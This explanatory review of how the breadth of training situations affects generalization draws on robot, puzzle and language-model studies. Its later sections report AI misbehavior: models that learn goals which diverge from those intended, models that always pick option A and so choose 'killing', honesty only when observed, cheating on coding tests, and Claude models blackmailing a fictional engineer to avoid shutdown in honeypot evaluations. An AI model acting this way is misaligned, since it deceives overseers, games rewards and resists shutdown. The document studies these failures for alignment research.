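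The starting point also differs. These networks began with random weights and had to learn a general rule from scratch. A language model has already been trained on a huge variety of text before alignment fine-tuning, and may already be able to reason about honesty in situations the fine-tuning data leave out. If so, it might need far fewer situations, because fine-tuning would only have to bring out that ability. But it might also have more capacity to memorize the situations it gets, since wider networks memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. Only experiments on language models, including the fixed-budget comparisons in the next section, can show which effect matters more.

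In most of these experiments, the prompt includes worked examples of the new task, which contain enough information to find the correct answer. A model facing an unfamiliar ethical dilemma usually gets no such examples and has to rely on what it learned in training about which considerations matter. Even with examples in the prompt, a network's success depends on what changes between training and testing. Goddard and colleagues changed only the tasks, and they cite other experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs changed instead.

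## More situations or more examples at a fixed budget

The experiments with small networks in the previous section show how breadth can change what a network learns, but not how a developer should divide a real budget. Experiments with robots and pretrained language models are more useful for that question if they fix either the number of examples or the number of training steps. Otherwise, the broader training set is usually also larger, and it is hard to tell whether breadth or size made the difference.

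### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

The trade is concrete in robot training, because a person has to record each example by hand. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate a task many times and a network learns to reproduce their movements. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports on more than 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers in many places. In one task, the robot tips a bottle over a mug and then puts the bottle on a coaster, and in another it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad. The researchers scored each robot from 0 to 1 in eight new environments, with two new objects in each.

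In the main experiment, each training environment had its own object. The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of these environment-object pairs. For the mouse task, a fit to the published scores gives

1 − score ≈ 1.26 × n^(−0.68)

where *n* is the number of pairs. Each doubling of *n* removes about 38 percent of the remaining gap. The researchers predict from their own fit that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. That is a long way to extrapolate from six points between 1 and 32 pairs, especially as the points bend away from the curve. At 32 pairs the formula gives a gap of 0.12, but the measured gap was 0.08, and at one pair it gives an impossible score below zero.

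Extra demonstrations of the same pairs stopped improving performance after about 50 per pair, or 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a separate experiment with 64 objects in 16 environments, the bottle robot scored 0.76 after 200 demonstrations and 0.73 after 6,400.

The power law doesn't describe a fixed budget, since more pairs also meant more demonstrations. But the researchers trained on subsets of the data too, and their scores can be regrouped by total. These are the results for the bottle task:

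| Total demonstrations | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| About 460 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| About 910 | not tested | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| About 1,820 | not tested | not tested | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The broadest training set, with 32 pairs, was clearly best when there were 910 demonstrations or more. With 230, it did worse than the 8-pair set, probably because each of its 32 pairs got only about 7 demonstrations. The mouse task shows a similar reversal at that budget, where 16 pairs scored 0.82 and 32 pairs scored 0.70. Each score comes from one trained network and 40 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the reversal appears in both tasks.

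These totals count a demonstration the same whether or not its environment is new, so the best choice under the budget formula would be one demonstration per pair. The robots seem to have needed more than 7 per pair, much as the image classifiers of Cioba and colleagues needed several images per class. But the robots did even worse with 230 demonstrations of just two pairs, scoring about 0.15 on both tasks.

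The researchers tested their recommendation of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two more tasks. In new environments, the robots succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts at folding towels and 90 percent of attempts at unplugging chargers. This efficiency depended heavily on pretraining. On the bottle task, a robot whose vision network had been pretrained on images scored 0.90, while one whose vision network was trained only on the demonstrations scored 0.03. So a few dozen situations can be enough when training mostly has to redirect abilities the network already has.

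### Later robot experiments

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that spread a fixed number of unique samples over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the robot trained in 104 locations performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. *HubEgo-100K* also notes a limit to the benefit of object variety in the 2024 results. With 16 environments, the bottle robot scored 0.74 when trained with one object in each and 0.73 when trained with four, even though training with four used about four times as many demonstrations.

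*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people doing household tasks, such as folding clothes. Predictions of people's movements in new scenes were better when four hours of recordings were spread over eight scenes rather than four. With two hours recorded in a single scene, predictions for a new person were better when the recordings came from up to 16 people rather than one. Extra people helped less once the recordings covered more scenes.

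However, no robot carried out the tasks in these comparisons. Punamiya and colleagues measured how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that this kind of error often does not track real performance. In one case, the network with the smaller prediction error scored 0.72 on the robot, while the one with the larger error scored 0.90.

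More examples also can't make up for a kind of situation that is missing from training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports simulated experiments in which robots received either a familiar instruction in a changed scene or a changed task in a familiar-looking scene. With the number of training steps fixed, robots trained on all the original demonstrations, rather than a quarter of them, still scored at least 34 points lower on these cases than on familiar ones. In a real-robot experiment with 400 demonstrations, performance improved when the scenes varied so that the same instruction called for different actions.

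### Different solutions to the same situation

Variety in how people perform a task is different from variety in situations, and it can do harm. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate demonstrations of a robot arm stacking cubes or inserting a peg. The arm passed through a point on a circle above its target before reaching the target. A wider circle produced more varied approaches to the same kind of target.

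For a given number of demonstrations, success first rose with this variety and then fell. A little variety prepares the robot for positions slightly off the usual path. With too much, the network is trained on several incompatible ways to make the same movement and has no basis for choosing between them. If half the demonstrations approach from the left and half from the right, a network that averages them may produce a path that nobody demonstrated.

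More competent learners, such as those with more data or an easier task, did best with less variety. For a large pretrained model, almost any increase in variety worsened results. In the budget formula, varied approaches raise the variance within situations without adding situations. The equivalent in alignment data would be several conflicting answers to one dilemma.

This may be one reason extra depth sometimes lowers performance. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports that for many combinations of task and learning method, success did not rise steadily with more demonstrations of a single task, and sometimes fell. The researchers suggest that the larger datasets also contained more varied movements, which did not necessarily help.

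### Ten kinds of puzzle or three

Interest in task variety for language models grew out of early *instruction tuning*, or fine-tuning a model on many tasks written as instructions. In experiments with Google's FLAN in 2021 and the Super-NaturalInstructions dataset in 2022, models did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on more kinds of task, but extra examples of each task soon stopped helping. Those results are mainly of historical interest because the models, unlike current ones, started out poor at following instructions.

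Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, tried something similar with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a model that could already follow instructions. They trained it on optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through dozens of cities or packing the most valuable items into a bag. A program rewarded valid answers, with higher rewards for better solutions. The researchers then tested the model on five benchmarks that contain no such puzzles and cover logic, mathematics (two benchmarks), science questions and instruction following.

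| Training | Average score on the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.4 |
| 1 puzzle type, best of six versions | 52.9 |
| 3 puzzle types | 53.0 |
| 5 puzzle types | 52.9 |
| 7 puzzle types | 53.1 |
| 10 puzzle types | 53.6 |
| Mathematics problems only | 53.9 |

The model trained on 3 types had about 3.3 times as many examples of each type as the model trained on 10, which implies that both had the same total number of examples. Li and colleagues write that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity".

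That wording is much too strong for a gap of 0.6 points. The researchers report no repeated runs, and the score barely changes between one type and seven. The GPQA Diamond benchmark has only 198 questions, so six more correct answers would move the average by as much as the gap. Most of the gap comes from olympiad mathematics and instruction following, and the other three benchmarks moved by 0.3 points or less. With all ten types, switching between reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the average by up to 0.7 points.

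The other rows of the table also count against the claim. Training on a single puzzle type raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for ten types, and training on mathematics problems alone did slightly better than training on all ten. The experiment can't show that diversity matters more than the total amount of data either, because the total didn't vary. It suggests that spreading the examples over ten types instead of three didn't lower scores on these tests.

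The training method mattered far more than the number of types. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 solutions, spread evenly over the same ten types, lowered the average from 50.4 to 38.4, so the model lost abilities it already had despite the breadth of the training data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, though, because another model wrote the solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learned from its own attempts.

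### Repeating a small dataset

A developer can also fix the number of training steps and choose between repeating a few examples and showing many examples less often. *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model learned rules about which actions are possible and what they do in artificial worlds, planning puzzles and computer programs. The training examples came from between 50 and 1,600 sources, such as different starting positions or programs. With 1,600 sources, each appeared about 1/32 as often as with 50.

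| Test on new cases | 50 sources | 1,600 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible in an artificial world | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| What an action leads to in an artificial world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Output of a program | 19.2% | 28.6% |
| Output of a program, with the order of executed lines given | 18.0% | 37.0% |

Training on more sources gave better results in every comparison in the table, although 800 sources were enough for most of the gain on the first test. Performance improved on 12 of the 13 kinds of planning puzzle. The researchers also trained three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on up to ten kinds of planning puzzle. In all 16 completed comparisons, training on 1,600 sources gave better results than training on 50. Each of these runs used 4,800 training examples, an average of 96 per source with 50 sources and 3 per source with 1,600.

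Long and colleagues also varied the length of the action sequences in training. A model trained only on sequences of 16 actions predicted the final state correctly in 64.4 percent of tests, averaged over several lengths. A model trained on the same number of examples, but with a mixture of lengths 1, 4, 8 and 16, reached 99.0 percent. Most of the improvement was at the shorter lengths, but the mixed model also did 0.3 points better on sequences of 16 actions, despite having seen fewer of them. These results come from a single training run.

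### When new situations bring new rules

Depth worked better than breadth when Long and colleagues increased the number of action types from 5 to 20 on the same training budget. They tested every model with the same questions about the five actions the models had all been trained on. Accuracy at predicting the result of an action fell from 98.7 to 47.7 percent. In a similar experiment, accuracy at choosing the next operation in a program fell from 92.6 to 79.0 percent. The larger models also got worse at identifying possible actions as the number of types grew, but by less.

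The two kinds of breadth probably had opposite effects because a new starting position is another example of a rule the model is already learning, while a new action type adds a new rule, whose examples replace examples of the old ones. Meng and colleagues' small networks likewise got worse at addition when they had more tasks to learn.

The test covered only the five shared actions, so it doesn't show that a developer should leave out the other 15. A model trained on just those five has had no practice with the rest. Narrow training works better when the extra rules don't matter later, or when the budget is too small for the model to learn them all.

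### When the total grows as well

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, varied both breadth and depth but did not trade one for the other. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. A program called a generator can produce many puzzles with the same rule, so each generator counts as one situation.

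The researchers varied depth by training three small models on 10 to 100 puzzles from each of 200 generators. They varied breadth by using 60 to 193 generators with 50 puzzles from each. The total number of puzzles therefore grew tenfold in the depth experiment and about threefold in the breadth experiment. Both increases improved average accuracy, but many generators that were hard with few puzzles remained hard with more.

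As breadth increased, accuracy rose from 39.3 to 51.6 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, from 39.1 to 45.0 percent in a Qwen model of a different design, and from 7.5 to 13.0 percent in a version of Google's T5Gemma. The test puzzles all came from 50 generators that every training set included, so these gains are not evidence of transfer to new rules. They do suggest that practice on some rules can help with others, since those 50 generators had at most 50 training puzzles each. But the larger training sets may also have meant more training steps.

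The gains were uneven too. Qwen3-1.7B improved on only 19 of the 50 generators and got markedly worse on one. On a separate test of puzzles from the original benchmark, which are also harder, its best score was 3.5 percent, compared with 54.4 percent on new puzzles from familiar generators.

*Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) has a similar result for a prosthetic hand. Training in 8 rooms instead of 2 raised the hand's success rate in new rooms from 44.2 to 57.4 percent. But if the extra rooms came with extra data, the budget wasn't fixed here either.

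### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What varied | What was fixed | Test distance | Which side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, about 230 demonstrations | 2 to 32 environment-object pairs | Approximate total of demonstrations | New environments and objects | A middle course, 8 or 16 pairs |
| The same study, about 910 demonstrations or more | 8 to 32 pairs | Approximate total of demonstrations | New environments and objects | Breadth |
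| 2025 experiment described in *HubEgo-100K* | 3 to 104 locations | Number of unique samples | New homes | Breadth |
| Punamiya and colleagues | 4 to 8 scenes | Four hours of recordings | New scenes and people, no robot | Breadth |
| Luo and colleagues | Variety of approach paths | Number of demonstrations | Same task | Moderate variety, or very little for a pretrained model |
| Li and colleagues | 3 to 10 puzzle types | Total examples, apparently | Unrelated benchmarks | Too close to call |
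| Long and colleagues, sources | 50 to 1,600 sources | Training steps | New cases, same rules | Breadth |
| Long and colleagues, sequence lengths | Length 16 only, or four lengths | Training steps and number of examples | New cases, trained and untrained lengths | Breadth |
| Long and colleagues, action types | 5 to 20 action types | Training steps | New cases, the five shared actions | Depth |
| Nishat and colleagues, depth | 10 to 100 puzzles per generator | 200 generators, but not the total | New puzzles, familiar generators | No trade; more depth helped unevenly |
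| Nishat and colleagues, breadth | 60 to 193 generators | 50 puzzles per generator, but not the total | New puzzles, familiar generators | No trade; more breadth helped unevenly |

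## Which features the training situations should vary

Most of the comparisons in the previous section measure breadth by counting situations. But even in a training set of thousands of situations, two features may always occur together, and a learner then scores equally well by following either one. Researchers call such features *confounded* and the training *underspecified*, because the examples fit more than one rule.

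### Honest, or honest when observed

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 dilemmas, and in every one somebody will check what the model reports. The first three rows of this table are typical of the training set, and the fourth is a possible addition.

| Situation | Will anyone check? | "Be honest" | "Be honest when observed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software test failed, and a manager will rerun it | Yes | Report the failure | Report the failure |
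| A used car has a fault, and a mechanic will inspect it | Yes | Disclose the fault | Disclose the fault |
| A charity lost money, and an auditor will read the accounts | Yes | Report the loss | Report the loss |
| A software test failed, and nobody will rerun it | No | Report the failure | Hide the failure if that pays |

The first three situations differ in topic, listener and stakes, but both rules lead to the same response in each. The rules lead to different responses only in the fourth situation. It is almost a copy of the first, so a developer who judged breadth by the variety of topics would probably leave it out.

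One separating situation may not be enough. If 10 of the 1,000 dilemmas are unobserved, "be honest when observed" still gives the right response at least 99 percent of the time. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. Let α be the share of training situations that separate the intended rule from a wrong one, and scale the scores from 0 to 1. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average score can end with the wrong rule whenever

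α ≤ ε

Writing more examples in the same proportions leaves α unchanged. Longer training might help by reducing ε, but if α is zero, even perfect training can't distinguish between the rules.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The training set was otherwise broad, with 100,000 computer-generated levels.

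When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning the learner's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues the wrong goal. The failure can be hard to see in the raw score. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the network got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so the network probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

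Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels made the network go for the coin far more often, and larger shares increased the rate further.

At least three rules fit the original training: "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall". The third fit because the coin always lay next to a wall. To separate it from "go right", the researchers let the character pass through the wall, and it ran on through all 114 times it got there. They could run this test only because they had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

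In another of their experiments, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following color rather than shape. The training data didn't favor either feature, so the preference for color must have come from the network or the training method.

### How many separating situations a learner needs

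The share of levels that must separate the intended goal from the wrong one varies by game, so the 2 percent figure from CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001 to 10 percent in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. In another, it earned rewards for opening chests but could learn to hoard keys instead. Training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal in both games until about 10 percent of the levels separated the two goals. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough, and training for much longer made the network slightly more robust.

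The amount of variation the feature needs is also unclear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun network trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the network kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

A developer can also search for separating situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the score the network achieved. A network with the wrong goal does badly on separating levels, so these methods replay those levels more often. In the corner game, all of the methods worked when 1 percent of levels were separating. The most advanced one worked in every game at every share above zero, but it needed the exact best possible score.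 When it used an estimate from experience instead, it did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests. All of the methods also need the reward to be correct in the separating levels.

### Language models that learned to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, repeated the design of CoinRun with ten language models. They used reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice math questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was therefore correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

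Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on new questions with shuffled options fell from 82 to 31 percent, and the model chose A 94 percent of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models largely kept their accuracy after the same training. Llama 3.1-8B is not among the smallest models tested, so size alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns.

The ability to do the math often remained. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found that on 66 percent of questions, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this on 19 percent of questions.

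The habit also spread beyond math. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 77 percent of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 27 percent after training with shuffled options. When a question offered a career killing people or a career of honest work, the model picked killing 84 percent of the time if it was option A and never if it was option B. This is a single question, and most of the larger models almost never picked killing, but the result shows that a confound with no ethical content can produce an unethical answer.

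Mishra and colleagues then trained the models further on math questions with shuffled options. Some models recovered, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70 percent of the time when killing was option A. Examples that separate the right rule from the wrong one may therefore leave part of the wrong rule in place if they are added later and only in one subject.

Real training data seldom confound two features perfectly. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data with a misleading pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of examples. In one dataset, the pattern was that correct answers contained a date. Accuracy was often lower at 90 percent than at 10, but some models did about as well or slightly better at 90. The 10 percent of examples without the pattern may sometimes have been enough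 to separate it from correctness, although results also depended on the task and training method.

A model can also learn both confounded features at once. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then responded in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts told it to always respond in Spanish, afterwards it mostly used only the capitals. An instruction can thus separate features that always appear together in the examples, much as explanations do in an experiment on cheese preferences that a later section covers.

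### Varying the stripes in a visual task

The same ambiguity arises when people practice. Someone who practices judging the tilt of a striped pattern may get better at judging tilt in general, or only at judging the tilt of those stripes in the part of the visual field where they appeared. Visual training usually has the narrower effect, and the improvement often disappears when the stripes or their location change.

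Manenti, Dizaji and Schwiedrzik tested in 2023 whether varying the stripes would change this. They had 28 people judge whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference. Two groups always saw the same *spatial frequency*, or fineness of the stripes, and two groups saw three frequencies in mixed order. The frequency did not affect the correct answer. One group of each kind got small, hard-to-see differences in tilt, and the other got larger ones. Every session had 441 trials, so the varied groups had less practice with each frequency.

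The researchers then tested everyone with a new frequency and at a new location. In the table, a positive score means the improvement was tied to the training conditions, and a score of zero or less means it transferred fully.

| Training | New frequency | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, one frequency | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Hard, three frequencies | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Easy, one frequency | −0.06 | 0.50 |
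| Easy, three frequencies | −0.35 | −0.31 |

Varying the frequency during training let people transfer what they had learned in the hard task to a new frequency. In the easy task, they could do this even without the variation. The new frequency lay between two of the trained ones, a weakness shared with Kerr and Booth's throwing experiment. However, an extra group whose trained frequencies were all higher or all lower than the new one also transferred better than the group trained on a single frequency.

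The varied groups learned the trained task about as well as the others, although with seven people per group, a modest disadvantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Variation does seem to slow learning in hearing tasks. *Auditory Discrimination Learning* notes that people take longer to learn to tell tones apart when the standard tone varies, though the learning transfers better.

The most surprising result is the transfer to a new location, because training never varied the location. The researchers attribute this to brain cells that respond to tilt at any spatial frequency, which also tend to cover a larger part of the visual field. If varied training makes people rely on those cells, the learning should carry over to new locations. The researchers also trained an image-recognition network on the task, and the less its units' responses depended on frequency, the better its learning transferred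 to a new frequency. However, the networks with varied training received three times as many images, so the extra data may account for part of their advantage.

If the explanation is right, varying some irrelevant features should help more than varying others. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (Akkoyunlu and Schwiedrzik, 2025) varied the contrast of the stripes for one group and their *phase*, meaning their exact position within the pattern, for another. The visual system becomes insensitive to phase at a later stage than to contrast, and cells at that later stage respond to a larger part of the visual field. Both groups improved about equally at the trained location. At a distant location, the smallest tilt people could detect fell by 1.99 degrees after training with varied phase and by 1.31 degrees after training with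 varied contrast.

That fits the prediction, but the paper's title overstates the result. The contrast group improved almost as much at the distant location as at the trained one, where it gained 1.40 degrees. The experiment had no group that trained on unvaried stripes, so it can't rule out that varying contrast helped. The analysis also included only 29 people.

### Augmentation and randomized simulation

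Machine-learning engineers vary irrelevant features on purpose. In *data augmentation*, they copy a training example, change something that shouldn't matter and keep the answer the same. Raviv and colleagues compare the human findings to this technique. In their example, rotating, recoloring or partly covering pictures of a fox slows a network's early learning but helps it recognize foxes later. In *domain randomization*, a simulator randomly sets features of each training situation, such as the lighting and friction in a robot's surroundings. The fourth row of the honesty table is an augmentation of the first, because it changes whether anyone will check but keeps the right response the same.

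Both methods only vary the features that an engineer chooses. CoinRun already generated its levels at random, but the coin stayed at the end.

Language models show the same limit. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond in the same way with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as a leading question, which made it less susceptible to them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how well such training generalizes by using four methods to train two small models to ignore hints like "I believe the answer is B". In training, the hint always came before the question. When it was in the same position in tests, every method removed at least 80 percent of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. When it came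 after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14 to 28 percent. One method depended much less on position in one of the models, so generalization doesn't depend only on the training data.

The models also learned to ignore correct hints about as much as wrong ones, which is a problem because users are sometimes right. Augmentation teaches a learner to ignore a feature, so it does harm if the feature should sometimes change the response.

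*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) reports broader transfer from reinforcement learning in which cues supported right and wrong answers equally often. A Qwen3-4B model trained only on claims about what most people think also resisted appeals to authority. Its performance held up when the cue was right, which is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' result because a model can do well on such questions if it already knows the answer. Gupta and colleagues measured how correct hints influenced a model on questions it got wrong without a hint.

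### Features nobody thought to vary

It is hard to change only one feature of a text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that language models often make unintended changes when they edit an answer, such as making it more formal. If a developer used a model to turn observed dilemmas into unobserved ones, the unobserved dilemmas might all share a style, which would be a new confound. The paper offers a partial remedy for training a model that scores answers, which is to pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, so that the model learns not to give credit for differences in style.

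A more basic objection is that nobody has a list of the ways prompts can differ, whereas an experimenter can list the ways one throw differs from another. Even with a list for prompts, just 20 yes-or-no features would give about a million combinations.

But separating rules takes far fewer situations than covering every combination of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, the chance that two particular features are both present or both absent in each of 20 situations is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So 20 random situations would almost certainly separate every pair, including pairs with features the developer never thought of. This is probably the best argument for collecting language situations from many different sources.

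The argument's first weakness is that a wrong rule can depend on several features at once. A model that is dishonest only when ten such conditions hold together would act dishonestly in 1 of 1,024 random situations, about a tenth of the share that was enough in the easiest of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games.

The other is that features in a real training set don't vary independently. Dilemmas from one team or generating model share patterns, and adding more from the same source won't separate a feature that never changes from the others. For example, a safety training set might consist entirely of plain conversations until someone adds tool definitions, as a later section describes. A learner may still generalize well to new values of a feature that never varied in training, as people did to a new location, but the training data can't guarantee it.

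Some features are hard to vary even when the developer knows about them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. To separate the two, the developer needs questions the engineer would get wrong and some other way to know the right answer.

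Observation raises a similar problem, because the developer has to observe the model's response in the fourth row of the honesty table to score it. That row separates the two rules only if the model takes the situation to be unobserved. A model that recognized the test could learn to be honest whenever a developer might be watching, which would fit all four rows.

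## What alignment training on a narrow set of situations does elsewhere

The most direct response to a failed test is to train the model on similar situations. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in honeypot evaluations, in one case by blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. The training greatly improved the test results but did little to improve behavior elsewhere. By contrast, about six weeks after Anthropic published this, OpenAI reported that training on conversations about health alone had improved a model's behavior in coding and other unrelated areas.

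### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three honeypots, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge found that the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them.

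| Training data | Size in tokens (words or word pieces) | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, good behavior with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row shows the right choice in a situation much like the test, but training on them removed only about a third of the misbehavior. Selecting transcripts with the model Anthropic used to score responses in reinforcement learning was even less effective.

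For the third row, while Claude wrote the responses, the researchers gave it extra instructions, such as to act transparently and respect established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the choice more. The scenarios were of the same kind and the amount of data was about the same, so neither breadth nor depth can explain the drop from 15 to 3 percent. A later section covers why the reasoning might matter so much.

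Training on honeypot scenarios produced little or no improvement on Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on a much smaller dataset of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, covered later, did as well on the honeypot evaluation and better on the wider assessment.

The honeypot data contained thousands of situations but covered a narrow range, the same combination that kept Goddard and colleagues' small networks from generalizing widely. The training also made the honeypots less useful as a warning. A low score had been some evidence that the model behaved well in general, but afterward it mostly reflected good behavior in honeypots.

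### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on these scenarios.

Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 gives weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two released models differ in more than their honeypot training. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also changed its alignment data in several other ways. The difference could therefore come from the other training Opus 4.5 received rather than from any limit on what Sonnet 4.5 learned.

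*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a benchmark from outside Anthropic, found almost no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that pressured them to misbehave, often over several turns of conversation. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.66 out of 5 and Opus 4.5 averaged 4.65. The gap that Anthropic describes therefore depends on which situations the tester chooses. The result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the benchmark may contain few situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training, and both models scored close to the maximum.

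### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misbehavior. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have generalized badly. The third explanation, which they think is largely responsible, is that nearly all of the alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the honeypots the model acted on its own with software tools. They argue that where the training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scenario like a dramatic story about an AI. In many such stories, the AI turns against people.

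Two experiments support this. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This may be because alignment training attached good behavior partly to the character called Claude. In the other experiment, researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chat data. This model misbehaved significantly less in honeypots than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas.

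These results show that expectations from pretraining affect behavior in honeypots, but they don't rule out the other explanations, because good stories might offset a bad incentive that came from somewhere else. The researchers also point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that run used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities damaged alignment.

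### Health conversations that changed other behavior

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) compares two models that received the same amount of reinforcement learning. They had the same data for 95 percent of the training. For the other 5 percent, one model stayed on standard data, while the other had conversations about health and was rewarded for beneficial behavior such as honesty and caution.

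The researchers then compared the two on 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them, by an average of 11.3 percentage points over all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and so was one decline. These are four of the evaluations, with higher scores meaning better behavior:

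| Evaluation | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The coding result is the most impressive because cheating on a programming task looks nothing like giving poor medical advice. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that transfer from health to other domains initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

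Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on similar conversations from many domains, in an experiment covered in the next section. To test whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible for its improvement, they trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original model improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult situations was therefore not enough without rewards for handling them well.

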